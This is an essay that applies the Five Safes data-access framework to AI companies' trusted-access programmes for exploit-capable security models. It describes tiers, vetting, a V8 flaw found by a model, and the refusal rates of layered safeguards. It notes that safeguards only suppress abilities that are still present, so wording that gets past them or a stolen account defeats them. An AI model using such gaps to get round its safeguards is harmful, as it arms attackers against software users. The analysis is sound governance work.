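# The Five Safes and accredited-researcher schemes as a model for giving security researchers access to exploit-capable AI

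## Two access problems: confidential records and exploit-capable models

The Five Safes is a framework for decisions about access to confidential data. It splits each decision into five parts: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. Statistical agencies use it when they let outside researchers work with records the agencies could never publish, such as a single company's survey returns. In the UK and Australia, the framework is used alongside accreditation, in which an official body checks people and organisations before they see any of the data.

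AI companies ran into a similar problem in 2026. Their newest models can find flaws in software and write working code that exploits them. These exploit-capable models are equally valuable to people who repair software and people who break into it. The companies have responded with trusted-access programmes, which give verified security workers a model with fewer restrictions on security tasks. Some of the requirements resemble those for using official microdata, such as proof of identity, a stated purpose and an employer's backing.

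### The problem at the Office for National Statistics

National statistical offices publish totals and averages, but researchers often need microdata, the records about individual people or businesses. For example, an economist who wants to know whether the firms that invested most in one year grew fastest in the next has to follow each firm over time, which a table of average productivity by industry doesn't allow. But removing a firm's name from its record may not hide its identity, since a county may have only one steelworks of that size.

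The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) faced this difficulty with its business data in the early 2000s. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which governed those records, made it worse because its drafters had thought only of aggregate tables. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) reports that the ONS needed long legal negotiations to make sure research access was lawful. At the beginning of 2003, the ONS board received a proposal for a "virtual" research data centre, where academics could analyse microdata under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework of four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs.

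Academic groups in the UK and the United States took up the four-part version from 2005, which is why American descriptions often still have only four parts. By 2008 the ONS had added a fifth, safe data. The original four described a single secure facility well enough, but the ONS also released files that anyone could download. It could not control who used those files or on what computers, so all the protection had to be in the data. The fifth part let the framework describe everything the ONS released, from open tables to data in the secure facility.

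The name "Five Safes" came later still. For some years people spoke of the "ONS security model" or the "VML security model", after the office's secure facility. Ritchie and Green, in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, date the change to around 2012 and credit Statistics New Zealand with suggesting it.

The framework then spread quickly. Green and Ritchie counted two references to it in academic literature from 2014 and 96 from 2022, with a sharp rise after 2020, when COVID-19 research increased demand for data governance. The statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway use it to describe their research centres. France's secure data centre already had its own arrangements and later fitted the Five Safes to them to make comparison with other countries easier. This is an insider's history, since Ritchie has written about the framework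 since at least 2008 and both he and Green defend it against its critics. But they acknowledge that it supplies questions but not answers, and they call one UK government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

UK law followed with the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which created a simple route to ONS data for the "approved researcher". The Digital Economy Act 2017 then set out principles for research access to public data more widely, with accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs. The remaining element of the Five Safes, safe data, in effect depends on the others, because officials can decide how much detail to supply once they know who wants the records, for what purpose and where they will use them.

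Australia changed more abruptly. Until 2014 the federal government kept data closed by default. After a critical review by the public auditors, the Australian Bureau of Statistics moved towards allowing research access by default and adopted the Five Safes to govern it. In 2017 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended that the whole federal government do the same. The Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 includes the resulting framework as the "Five Data Sharing Principles". Ritchie and Green say the name was changed partly because the word "safe" causes trouble among people outside the field.

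Each "safe" in the framework is a scale, and an agency can relax one control if the others make up for it. But the word "safe" suggests a yes-or-no judgement, and in the early 2010s some organisations concluded that every part of a system had to be safe in the ordinary sense. A question defines each safe better than its name does. The table pairs the questions, adapted from Green and Ritchie, with the answers the ONS gives for its own Secure Research Service.

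| Element | Key question | Answer at the ONS |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The research must be ethical and bring a public benefit |
| Safe people | How far can the agency trust these users? | Users must have training and accreditation |
| Safe settings | How well does the working environment protect the data? | Users connect through secure technology, from approved locations |
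| Safe data | Do the records hold the right amount of detail? | Staff de-identify the records before anyone has access |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | Staff check that results identify nobody |

### From application to released result

Suppose an economist wants to use confidential records to find out whether firms that export more also pay better. Under the Digital Economy Act, the economist would seek access through the UK Statistics Authority, the statutory body that accredits researchers, projects and computing environments. Its *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the steps.

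The economist must first become an accredited researcher, which requires evidence of suitable qualifications or experience and, in many cases, passing a training course on the safe use of data. The authority publishes the names of all accredited researchers who work under the Act. Accreditation alone does not give access to any dataset, because researchers may use data only for accredited projects on which they are named.

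So the project needs its own approval. The economist applies to the trusted research environment where the work will take place. This is a locked-down computer system where approved researchers can analyse confidential data but cannot take it away. The application must show that the research is lawful, transparent, ethically appropriate and in the public interest, that the data suit the question, and that everyone on the team is accredited. A Research Accreditation Panel oversees these decisions. The public body that owns the data must also agree to its use, so a project that meets every criterion can still be refused. The Act does not cover data that public bodies hold for providing health services or adult social care.

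If the answer is yes, specialist staff prepare the records. They link datasets if the project needs it, and process them until nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person or business from them, even by combining them with other data. The economist then logs in and works inside the environment, which has passed an assessment against the security controls of ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The analysis may take months, and the results are still in the environment when it ends.

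Before the economist can take results out and publish them, staff review them for anything that could identify a person or firm, a step called output checking. A table of average wages, for example, may be harmless unless one of its cells is based on a single employer.

In July 2026 the ONS counted 868 current projects in the Secure Research Service, of which 254 had started in the previous twelve months. If the total is roughly steady, the average project stays open for more than three years. The service is the ONS's own and is one of several trusted research environments that work under the Act, so the national total must be higher.

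### What an exploit-capable model does

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its makers never intended. An exploit is code that uses the mistake. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to require scarce human skill and often weeks of work, but the most capable AI models now do both.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in which the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8's compiler sometimes skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which turned an undefined value into a very large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, the compiler could wrongly treat the item as existing and omit the usual check on the list's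 length. An attacker could use this to read or overwrite memory belonging to something else, and possibly to run code inside the sandbox, the walled-off area where Chrome keeps untrusted programs. Breaking out of V8's own inner sandbox would generally take a second vulnerability, which the model also found.

OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. Google fixed the flaw. An attacker would have done the same work up to the point of reporting it.

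Defenders need exploits for routine work. A large codebase can have a long list of suspected flaws, and a working exploit is the best proof that one of them needs urgent attention. Rerunning the exploit after a repair shows whether the repair worked. Penetration testers also attack clients' live systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

One of the test prompts that OpenAI published is a request for a tool that bypasses the permission prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A penetration tester might want this for an exercise that a client has ordered, but a thief could use the same code to take over somebody's accounts. The model could not tell the two apart from the wording, because the text it receives does not establish who is asking, whose machine the tool will run on or whether the owner has agreed.

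AI companies therefore use training, filters and monitoring to refuse or block dangerous requests. Because these safeguards rely mainly on the request itself, they also stop defenders. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI accepts that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

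OpenAI also measured the effect of each layer of safeguards by recording how often its models complied with requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer filters removed, so nearly all of the remaining refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI designed the test itself and filled it with the most sensitive kinds of work, so the low figures don't indicate how often the general model refuses everyday defensive work. For the kinds of requests tested, though, the decision to grant access matters a great deal, because it gives the user a model that completes almost all of them instead of almost none.

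### The access programmes

OpenAI moved first, introducing Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that approved users are still banned from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing.

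Anthropic followed on 7 April with Project Glasswing, which was much narrower. About 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had decided not to release generally, to look for flaws in the software they were responsible for. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The purpose, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

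OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses similar reasoning and speaks of a "defender's window". Statistical records, such as a person's medical history or a firm's accounts, can stay sensitive for decades, whereas withholding a model protects people only until an equally capable one is easy to get.

About a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI widened its own programme. It added access tiers that set which security tasks the model will do and what the user must prove, and it gave users in the highest tiers a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists Bank of America, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase among the organisations involved. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities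 and safeguards.

The programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has had two tiers since August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Red adds the specialised models and covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. At the launch, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, according to OpenAI, only businesses could apply for Red, although a few individuals had access as an exception. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval on top of Red. When it was released on 5 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, because of concern about misuse.

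Anthropic's wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, began with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced this with three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter conditions for each successive tier. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government identity document, and may also need to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and provide evidence of its testing work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference and denial-of-service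 attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

Google also has a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners, called Fairwind, which Flynn (2026) announced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google launched a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 1 October and gave it first to a select group of Fairwind's defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicant organisations, covering their security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give the specialised model only to their internal security teams, and must track which employees use it.

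| Company and tier | Who may apply | Work that the tier covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids |
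| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking that repairs work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis |

All three companies reserve their most permissive access for organisations. A security researcher without an employer can get lower-tier access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but access for full exploit development normally requires an institution to apply, choose the users and take responsibility for them. The institution acts as a sponsor, though the company may not use that term.

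These schemes developed separately from official statistics, and no published proposal appears to apply all five controls to exploit-capable models. The literature on the Five Safes does discuss AI. Green and Ritchie report a debate over whether an AI system that works on confidential data belongs under people, settings or outputs, and cite a review which found that the existing five could accommodate AI models. The concern in that debate is that the AI might leak the data, whereas an exploit-capable model is dangerous because of what it can do for its user. The two systems therefore have to be compared from the facts on each side, one control at a time, to see which parts of a system designed to stop records getting out also apply to a model that is useful only for what it produces.

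## How the five controls combine, and what takes the place of the data

An agency can ask about people, projects, settings, data and outputs one at a time, but it has to judge the answers together, because a strong control can make up for a weak one or fail along with it.

### One dataset in three versions

Green and Ritchie illustrate this with a single dataset that an agency releases in three versions. Anyone can download the first from the internet. Only people who accept a licence can download the second, and the third never leaves a controlled facility.

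| Control | Open file | Licensed download | Controlled facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some (online application) | High (a person reviews the application) |
| People | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
| Settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Outputs | None | None | High (staff review every result) |
| Data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (for example, little geographical detail) | Minimal (direct identifiers removed) |

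The open file has to be harmless in itself, since the agency can't control how people use it. The licensed version goes to users the agency has some reason to trust, but well-meaning people still lose laptops and email the wrong attachment, so the agency removes some detail. In the facility, the other controls are strong enough that staff can leave in almost everything except names and other direct identifiers.

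According to *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on a website devoted to the framework, the data in a trusted research environment can be very "unsafe", meaning highly detailed, yet the overall use can still be safe. Ritchie's 2017 conference paper, *The 'Five Safes'*, compares this to eating out. An expensive restaurant and a cheap café differ in price, quality and speed, but people can have a good meal at either.

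Agencies have options between these three. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes one that the US Census Bureau used for its Survey of Income and Program Participation. Researchers wrote their code using artificial records that resembled the real ones. The bureau then ran the code on the confidential file and reviewed the results before releasing them. Bailie and Gong rate the agency's control in this arrangement as high for projects and outputs, but medium for people, settings and data.

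With so many possible combinations, planning can easily go in circles. For example, whether a proposed use of data is appropriate may depend on who will use it and where. Ritchie wants planners to discuss the purpose on its own first, assuming that suitable users and facilities can be found. The IT designers can likewise assume that users will have whatever training the system needs. Everyone then checks whether the separate decisions fit together, for instance whether the planned training suits the system the designers built.

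### Data detail as the residual

Under the Digital Economy Act, officials in effect decide how detailed the data can be only once they know the people, the project and the setting. Ritchie recommends this order in general and lets the other choices determine how much detail is permitted.

If the economist studying whether exporting firms pay better works inside a controlled facility, the agency can leave each firm's county and exact number of employees in the records. If the economist wants to take the file home, the agency might replace the county with a region and the exact number with a range such as 50 to 249. Both changes make firms harder to recognise, but they also make the research worse. Ritchie leaves this step until last, reasoning that data access exists to serve users, so an agency should remove detail only when it has no better way to protect people.

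His original version applied to both of the controls he calls statistical, which are data and outputs. Green and Ritchie later mention only data, and they stress that the order is a suggestion. Sometimes the level of detail in the data is already fixed, perhaps because a team collected it before anyone considered research access, and the other controls have to fit it. Green and Ritchie also describe an attempt by Boniface and colleagues to define "red lines", limits that no combination of controls can override. One is that an agency may release data without restrictions only after full anonymisation.

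Under the residual principle, however, each time an agency adds detail because it trusts the other controls, a mistake in those controls becomes more harmful. The open file protects people even from a dishonest reader because it leaves out the sensitive detail, while the detailed records in the facility protect them only if the agency was right about the researcher, the project and the system.

### Controls that fail together

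Strengthening one control to make up for another works best when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose that people and settings were the only controls. A simple trade-off would treat them as separate quantities:

safe use = f(people, setting)

Green and Ritchie argue that the real relationship is closer to this:

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

A researcher's chance of making a mistake depends on the IT system, and how well the system works depends on the researcher's training. An agency therefore can't score each control separately and add up the scores.

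Suppose an agency has four controls that each miss 10% of attempted misuse. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that all the failures have the same cause, such as an attacker who has taken over an approved researcher's account. The account belongs to a real researcher with a clean record and an approved project, so it passes the checks on people and projects. The system accepts the login, and the staff who review outputs see plausible work under a name they know. Any attempt that gets past one control then gets past them all, so 1 in 10 succeeds.

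Even a rare common cause of failure makes attempts far more likely to succeed. If such a cause defeats every control in one attempt in a hundred, and the controls fail independently in the other 99, slightly more than 1 in 100 attempts will succeed. That is about a hundred times the rate for fully independent controls. An agency that tested each control separately would measure a miss rate of about 10% in all three cases, so it could not tell them apart.

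Bailie and Gong call the five elements "related yet independent", while Green and Ritchie say independence is one of the few things the Five Safes definitely don't have. These statements are compatible if they refer to different kinds of independence. An agency can choose its controls independently, for example by changing its training without changing its computers, but the protection they give is not independent because one event can defeat both.

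### The case against the framework

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) base much of their criticism in *Not fit for Purpose* on this dependence. Supporters of the framework had compared it to a graphic equaliser, on which a sound engineer raises one slider to balance another. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison, because one failure can bring down the rest.

Most of their examples begin with a person who turns out to be untrustworthy. Applicants write their own project descriptions, so a dishonest one can describe a harmless study and then do something else. A remote system can stop people from copying files, but a determined user can record the screen and extract the data from the images. The other controls also affect how people behave. People may look up a neighbour or a former partner out of curiosity, and good auditing makes this less likely because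 they expect to be caught.

Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework gives no preference to strong technical measures. Their main example is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record cannot multiply the probability of any result by more than e^ε, where ε is a number the agency chooses. If ε is 0.1, including a particular person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Many older methods of de-identification offer no such guarantee, and researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that an organisation believed was safe. An organisation can still follow the Five Safes while using one of these weaker methods, and declare its data safe.

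They also object that the framework treats risk as static. Cryptographers rate an encryption key length as secure until a certain date, against an attacker with certain resources. A Five Safes assessment has no expiry date, even though new datasets keep appearing that somebody could link to the old one. People's motives also change, and research projects rarely follow their original plans exactly.

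Two of the three critics, Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), took the argument further in *Consultation Response "Data Availability and Transparency Bill"*, a submission on Australia's draft data-sharing law. They point out that no technical barrier stops an accredited organisation from cheating, and that the cheating may leave no evidence. For example, the organisation could use government data to train a model for targeted advertising and then delete the data.

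Green and Ritchie reply directly in a single sentence, accusing the critics of attacking a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. This is partly fair, since Culnane and colleagues do spend a lot of time on the word. But the critics also describe safety as a position on a continuum. They object that nobody has defined the continuum and that different organisations could not apply it consistently. Green and Ritchie's reply does not address that objection.

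A better answer comes from Green and Ritchie's general argument against putting numbers on the safes. Software can calculate the risk of re-identification to many decimal places, but only after someone has made assumptions about the attacker's motives, knowledge, time and access to other data. No model can estimate how likely an authorised user is to sell market-sensitive information. They conclude that it is more honest to make an open, subjective judgement than to give a precise number based on guesses. They also accept that an organisation can use the framework badly, and blame the implementation when that happens.

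Differential privacy works even if the person reading the results is dishonest, which is a good reason to prefer it where it meets the researchers' needs. But Culnane and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it removes the need for the Five Safes. They are thinking of aggregate statistics, whereas an economist who follows individual firms from year to year usually needs the records. Bailie and Gong add that differential privacy doesn't account for how sensitive the data are. The same guarantee can apply to patients with a stigmatised disease and to coffee-shop customers' choice of milk. Differential privacy also doesn't help an agency assess the people, the project or the setting.

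The objection about time is stronger, and Green and Ritchie offer little in reply. They discuss a proposal from the Australian Computer Society for a "safe lifecycle", which would cover archiving and changes in sensitivity, and think the existing five parts could accommodate it. An agency can reassess its decisions every year, but the framework doesn't require it to.

The two sides agree that the controls affect one another but disagree about whether a strong control can make up for a weak one. The answer probably depends on whether the threat is carelessness or dishonesty. An isolated computer system prevents a careless researcher from losing the file, however poor the training was, and Culnane and colleagues accept that remote systems have this benefit. A dishonest researcher is more likely to defeat several controls at once. The equaliser is therefore a reasonable picture of protection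 against accidents, but the house of cards better describes protection against deliberate abuse.

This matters for security work because the users' incentives differ. Culnane and Rubinstein accept that rules without technical barriers may be more acceptable for organisations that depend on future access to data. Many academic economists depend on it too, since losing access could end a line of research. An AI company has to expect that some applicants will want an exploit-capable model for a single profitable crime and won't care what happens to their account afterwards.

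### Access tiers in place of data detail

People, projects, settings and outputs have fairly obvious counterparts in a trusted-access programme, but the counterpart to data is less obvious. A statistical agency gives researchers records, which it can make less detailed, whereas an AI company gives security workers the use of a model's capabilities. The literature on the framework offers limited help, because Green and Ritchie cover only research and regard operational uses as a different kind of problem.

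The closest counterpart to the level of detail is the range of tasks the model will carry out. Anthropic gives all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program the same models and changes only the cyber safeguards, not those in other fields such as biology.

| Level of access | Work that it allows |
|---|---|
| No special access | Reviewing code, repairing known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Defense Access | Running security operations, responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, ranking and confirming flaws |
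| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools, developing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure for testing, research into the most severe techniques |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

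An older Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of division. Activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stay blocked even for verified users. Verified defenders can apply to have blocks lifted on dangerous activities that have legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. The permanent bans resemble the removal of names from the records in the controlled facility, which the agency does even for its most trusted researchers because their work doesn't need the names.

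Above that minimum, the tier works much like Ritchie's residual. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, applicants would submit a single form and Anthropic would place them in the highest tier their information supported. The company thus assessed the people, the work and the security controls before deciding how much ability to release. Applicants now choose a tier and provide the proof it requires, but those who qualify only for a lower tier receive it while the review continues.

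Anthropic recommends the same approach inside an organisation. Specialized Access should go to the small group whose work is still blocked in the tier below, Red Team Access to people who test systems by attacking them, and Defense Access to the rest of the security team and others doing similar work. Everyone else should get no special access. A statistical agency applies the same principle when it asks whether a file contains more detail than the project needs.

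OpenAI's specialised models fit the comparison slightly differently. The company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, so switching to it from a general model is more like receiving a different file than receiving the same file with fewer columns hidden. Either way, the company decides how much ability a user gets after considering who is asking and why.

### How an ability differs from a record

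Confidential records mainly endanger the people and businesses they describe. If a file covers 5,000 firms, an agency can examine it to make a first estimate of how badly a leak would hurt them, and can take special care with the few that are easiest to recognise. An exploit-capable model has no equivalent list of potential victims. A user can attack a hospital, a bank or a stranger's phone with it, and the damage depends on the target and on how many people use the same software. A company therefore can't judge the danger by examining the model alone.

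Safeguards on a model also work differently from removing data. When an agency removes the county from a firm's record, no query of the file can recover it, though a researcher might still work out where the firm is from other sources, as Culnane and colleagues warn. Safeguards on a model suppress an ability that is still there, so a user who finds wording that gets past them can use it, and so can someone who steals a higher-tier account.

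Safeguards can also fail by blocking permitted work, and Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse requests their tier allows. The boundary of a tier is a prediction about which requests the safeguards will block, so it is less certain than the contents of a data file, which either includes a column or doesn't.

An AI company that keeps the model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access. An agency that releases data as a licensed download has less control, because if a user works out how to identify people in the file, the agency can't fix the copies already on other people's computers. In this respect, a trusted-access programme is closer to the controlled facility, where the agency keeps the records and can close an account.

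The largest difference is what happens over time. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, written when Mythos Preview was new, reports that the most capable models of the previous year could find security flaws but could not reliably exploit them. It describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could consistently break through the sandboxes in modern browsers and operating systems, while other leading models still failed. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. By October 2026, an individual researcher could apply for later Mythos models through Defense Access, although the safeguards at that level still restricted exploit development.

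Meanwhile, other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot check who uses their models, and users can remove the safeguards. As open-weight models improve, restricting access to a given ability achieves less. Suppose a criminal could produce 20 working exploits a month with a restricted model, but only 2 with the best open-weight one. Denying the criminal the restricted model prevents 18 exploits a month. If the criminal could produce 18 with a new open-weight model, the same restriction would prevent only 2.

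The restriction also hinders defenders less by then, because anyone the company refuses can use the open-weight model too. The remaining burden is mostly the work of checking applicants, which brings little benefit. But the companies' newest models may have abilities that no open-weight model can match, and restricting those models would still be worthwhile.

Old records, by contrast, can become more dangerous as people publish other data that someone could link to them. A decision that was right at the start can become wrong for both records and models, so Culnane and colleagues' comparison with encryption keys fits access tiers well. A company could give each restricted task a review date and lift the restriction once freely available models perform the task equally well.

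### The argument for transfer

The case for using the Five Safes with exploit-capable models rests on four premises:

1. The risk of giving someone access depends on how they use the resource, as well as on the resource itself.
2. A company or an accrediting body can learn enough about people, their institutions and their projects to predict how they will use it.
3. Controls on settings and outputs can prevent or detect much of the misuse that the earlier checks miss.
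4. The system can decide quickly enough to help honest users, and has enough authority to make abuse costly.

If all four premises are true, a company can give approved users abilities that it could not safely give to everyone. The first is the most basic, because if it were false, checking who the users are would be pointless.

One way to test the premise is to write expected harm as the probability of misuse multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose two groups use the same model for the same length of time, and misuse by either would be equally damaging. If 1 in 100 users in the first group would misuse the model, and 1 in 10,000 in the second, the expected harm per user is 100 times higher in the first group. The premise is true if real groups differ in this way by enough to matter.

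For most security work they clearly exist. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work because cybersecurity is dual-use. For example, OpenAI's researchers reported the V8 flaws to Google, but a criminal could have used the same flaws to attack people who had not yet updated Chrome.

Anthropic also considers where the results of the work may go. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will pass on the capabilities or use them for another purpose. This caution makes sense only if some of the risk comes from outside the model.

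The premise is weaker at the two extremes. Repairing a known flaw is nearly always harmless, so a company gains little by finding out who wants to do it. Writing ransomware has so little defensive value that companies should not allow it even for people with good reputations. Checks on people and projects are useful mainly for the work in between, such as developing exploits and attacking systems with permission. The companies created their higher tiers for this same work.

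Some of the risk does not come from approved users. Someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without any safeguards, however carefully the company had chosen its customers. Statistical agencies face the same problem with stolen records. This is consistent with the premise, which is only that use is part of the risk.

The first premise holds within those limits, and it may matter even more for models than for records. An economist can study wages without identifying the firms, so an attempt to identify one is a warning sign. But a penetration tester's request can be identical to a criminal's, as with the tool for Keychain, so the wording doesn't distinguish them.

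## Safe people: what accreditation shows about a person

A statistical agency or an AI company can predict how people will use their access only if it can learn enough about them beforehand. "Trusted" can refer to a person's identity, competence, intention or accountability. Identity means that people are who they say they are, and competence means that they can do the work without causing accidental damage. Intention is what they plan to do with the access. Accountability means that someone can trace misuse to them and penalize them for it. A person can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. An economist with a genuine passport and a doctorate may still plan to sell a company's unpublished figures, and an honest one may email the wrong file by mistake.

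### What the UK scheme checks

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) sets the UK's rules for accredited researchers, and the ONS publishes guidance on how to meet them. The authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new criteria, ran from 31 July to 23 October and reported more than 6,400 accredited researchers. No decision appears to have followed by early December, so the existing rules presumably still apply.

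| Requirement | Existing rules | 2026 proposal | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Substantial mathematics or statistics, lower second class or above | Training in analytical or research methods | Competence |
| Alternative to the degree | Three years' quantitative research | Two years' applied research | Competence |
| Training | A course on handling data safely, with a test | A course on the same subjects | Competence |
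| Identity | Authority takes steps to verify it | Unchanged | Identity |
| Declaration | Researcher signs a promise to protect the data | Unchanged, but the authority may ask for it again | Accountability |
| Public register | Researcher's name appears, with rare exceptions | Unchanged | Accountability |
| Expiry | After five years | Unchanged | Competence |

Under the proposal, more people could qualify, such as a sociologist whose degree taught mixed methods but too little statistics for the existing rules. Expiry is a check on competence, because at renewal the ONS reviews the researcher's qualifications or experience again and the researcher retakes the test. Renewal does not include checking whether the person has since run into debt or fallen out with an employer.

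Neither set of criteria specifies how the authority should verify identity. The ONS asks applicants for their name, organisation and an email address there, and separately confirms their qualifications or experience. A university email address is reasonable evidence of identity, because the university has probably met the person and seen their documents. But this evidence depends on the employer's checks, so someone without an employer can't supply it.

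Health research has sometimes relied on employers even more. Funders often require researchers to be "bona fide", a standard that, according to *Piloting a Safe Health Researcher course*, rests on untested assumptions about people's credentials. The university vouches for the researcher, who may also take a short online security course. The Digital Economy Act scheme improves on this by setting its own test.

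No row in the table provides much evidence of a person's intentions. The authority invites applicants to mention anything that might count against them, but a dishonest applicant will not do so. Under the 2018 criteria, staff who prepare or host the data should have security clearance suited to its sensitivity, but this does not apply to researchers.

People who don't yet meet the requirements can apply for provisional accreditation, which lasts three years. They need a fully accredited supervisor who works for the same organisation, oversees all their projects and accepts responsibility if they break the terms of their declaration. The supervisor makes up for their missing experience and gives the authority a second person to hold responsible.

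### Honest mistakes, and what training changes

Ritchie and his co-authors think agencies should worry less about malice than about ordinary human failings. Five Safes' *What is a Safe Person?* says agencies should expect users to make silly mistakes and look for ways around tiresome procedures.

*User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, by Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie, has the best figures for this view. Over ten years and about 6,000 visits, one controlled facility recorded three deliberate acts of misuse and about ten mistakes. In the worst case, a group of researchers found a flaw in the controls and spent several months downloading a dataset piece by piece. They wanted the data on their own computers for convenience and had no interest in identifying anyone.

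Hafner and colleagues know of no case in which a researcher maliciously tried to identify people in a licensed or secure file. They concede that a successful attempt could have gone unnoticed, but think that considering this possibility doesn't help in practice. They also doubt that agencies are hiding such cases, because the people who run data facilities are a small community and discuss their failures freely.

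The record is reassuring for statistics, but it cannot rule out rare abuse. If a malicious act occurred independently in 1 visit in 2,000, a facility would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 6,000 visits. This assumes that staff would notice every attempt. The piecemeal download is a reason to doubt that, since accredited people took data out for months and could have passed it to a criminal.

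The findings do support training, which is meant to reduce mistakes and shortcuts. In 2017 the ONS commissioned Green and Ritchie to design a new course. Three organisations now teach it using the same materials and test, according to the website Safe Researcher Training. The course covers data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and how to check statistical results for confidential details.

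*Using Pedagogical and Psychological Insights to Train Analysts Using Confidential Data* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) explains that the course aims to change behaviour more than to deliver information. Older courses treated researchers as potential intruders and warned them about fines, prison and loss of access. Green and Ritchie think this sets trainers and researchers against each other. They argue that academics work mainly out of interest, so a course should make them feel part of a community that looks after the data. They want people to report mistakes, and to question an awkward rule instead of quietly working around it.

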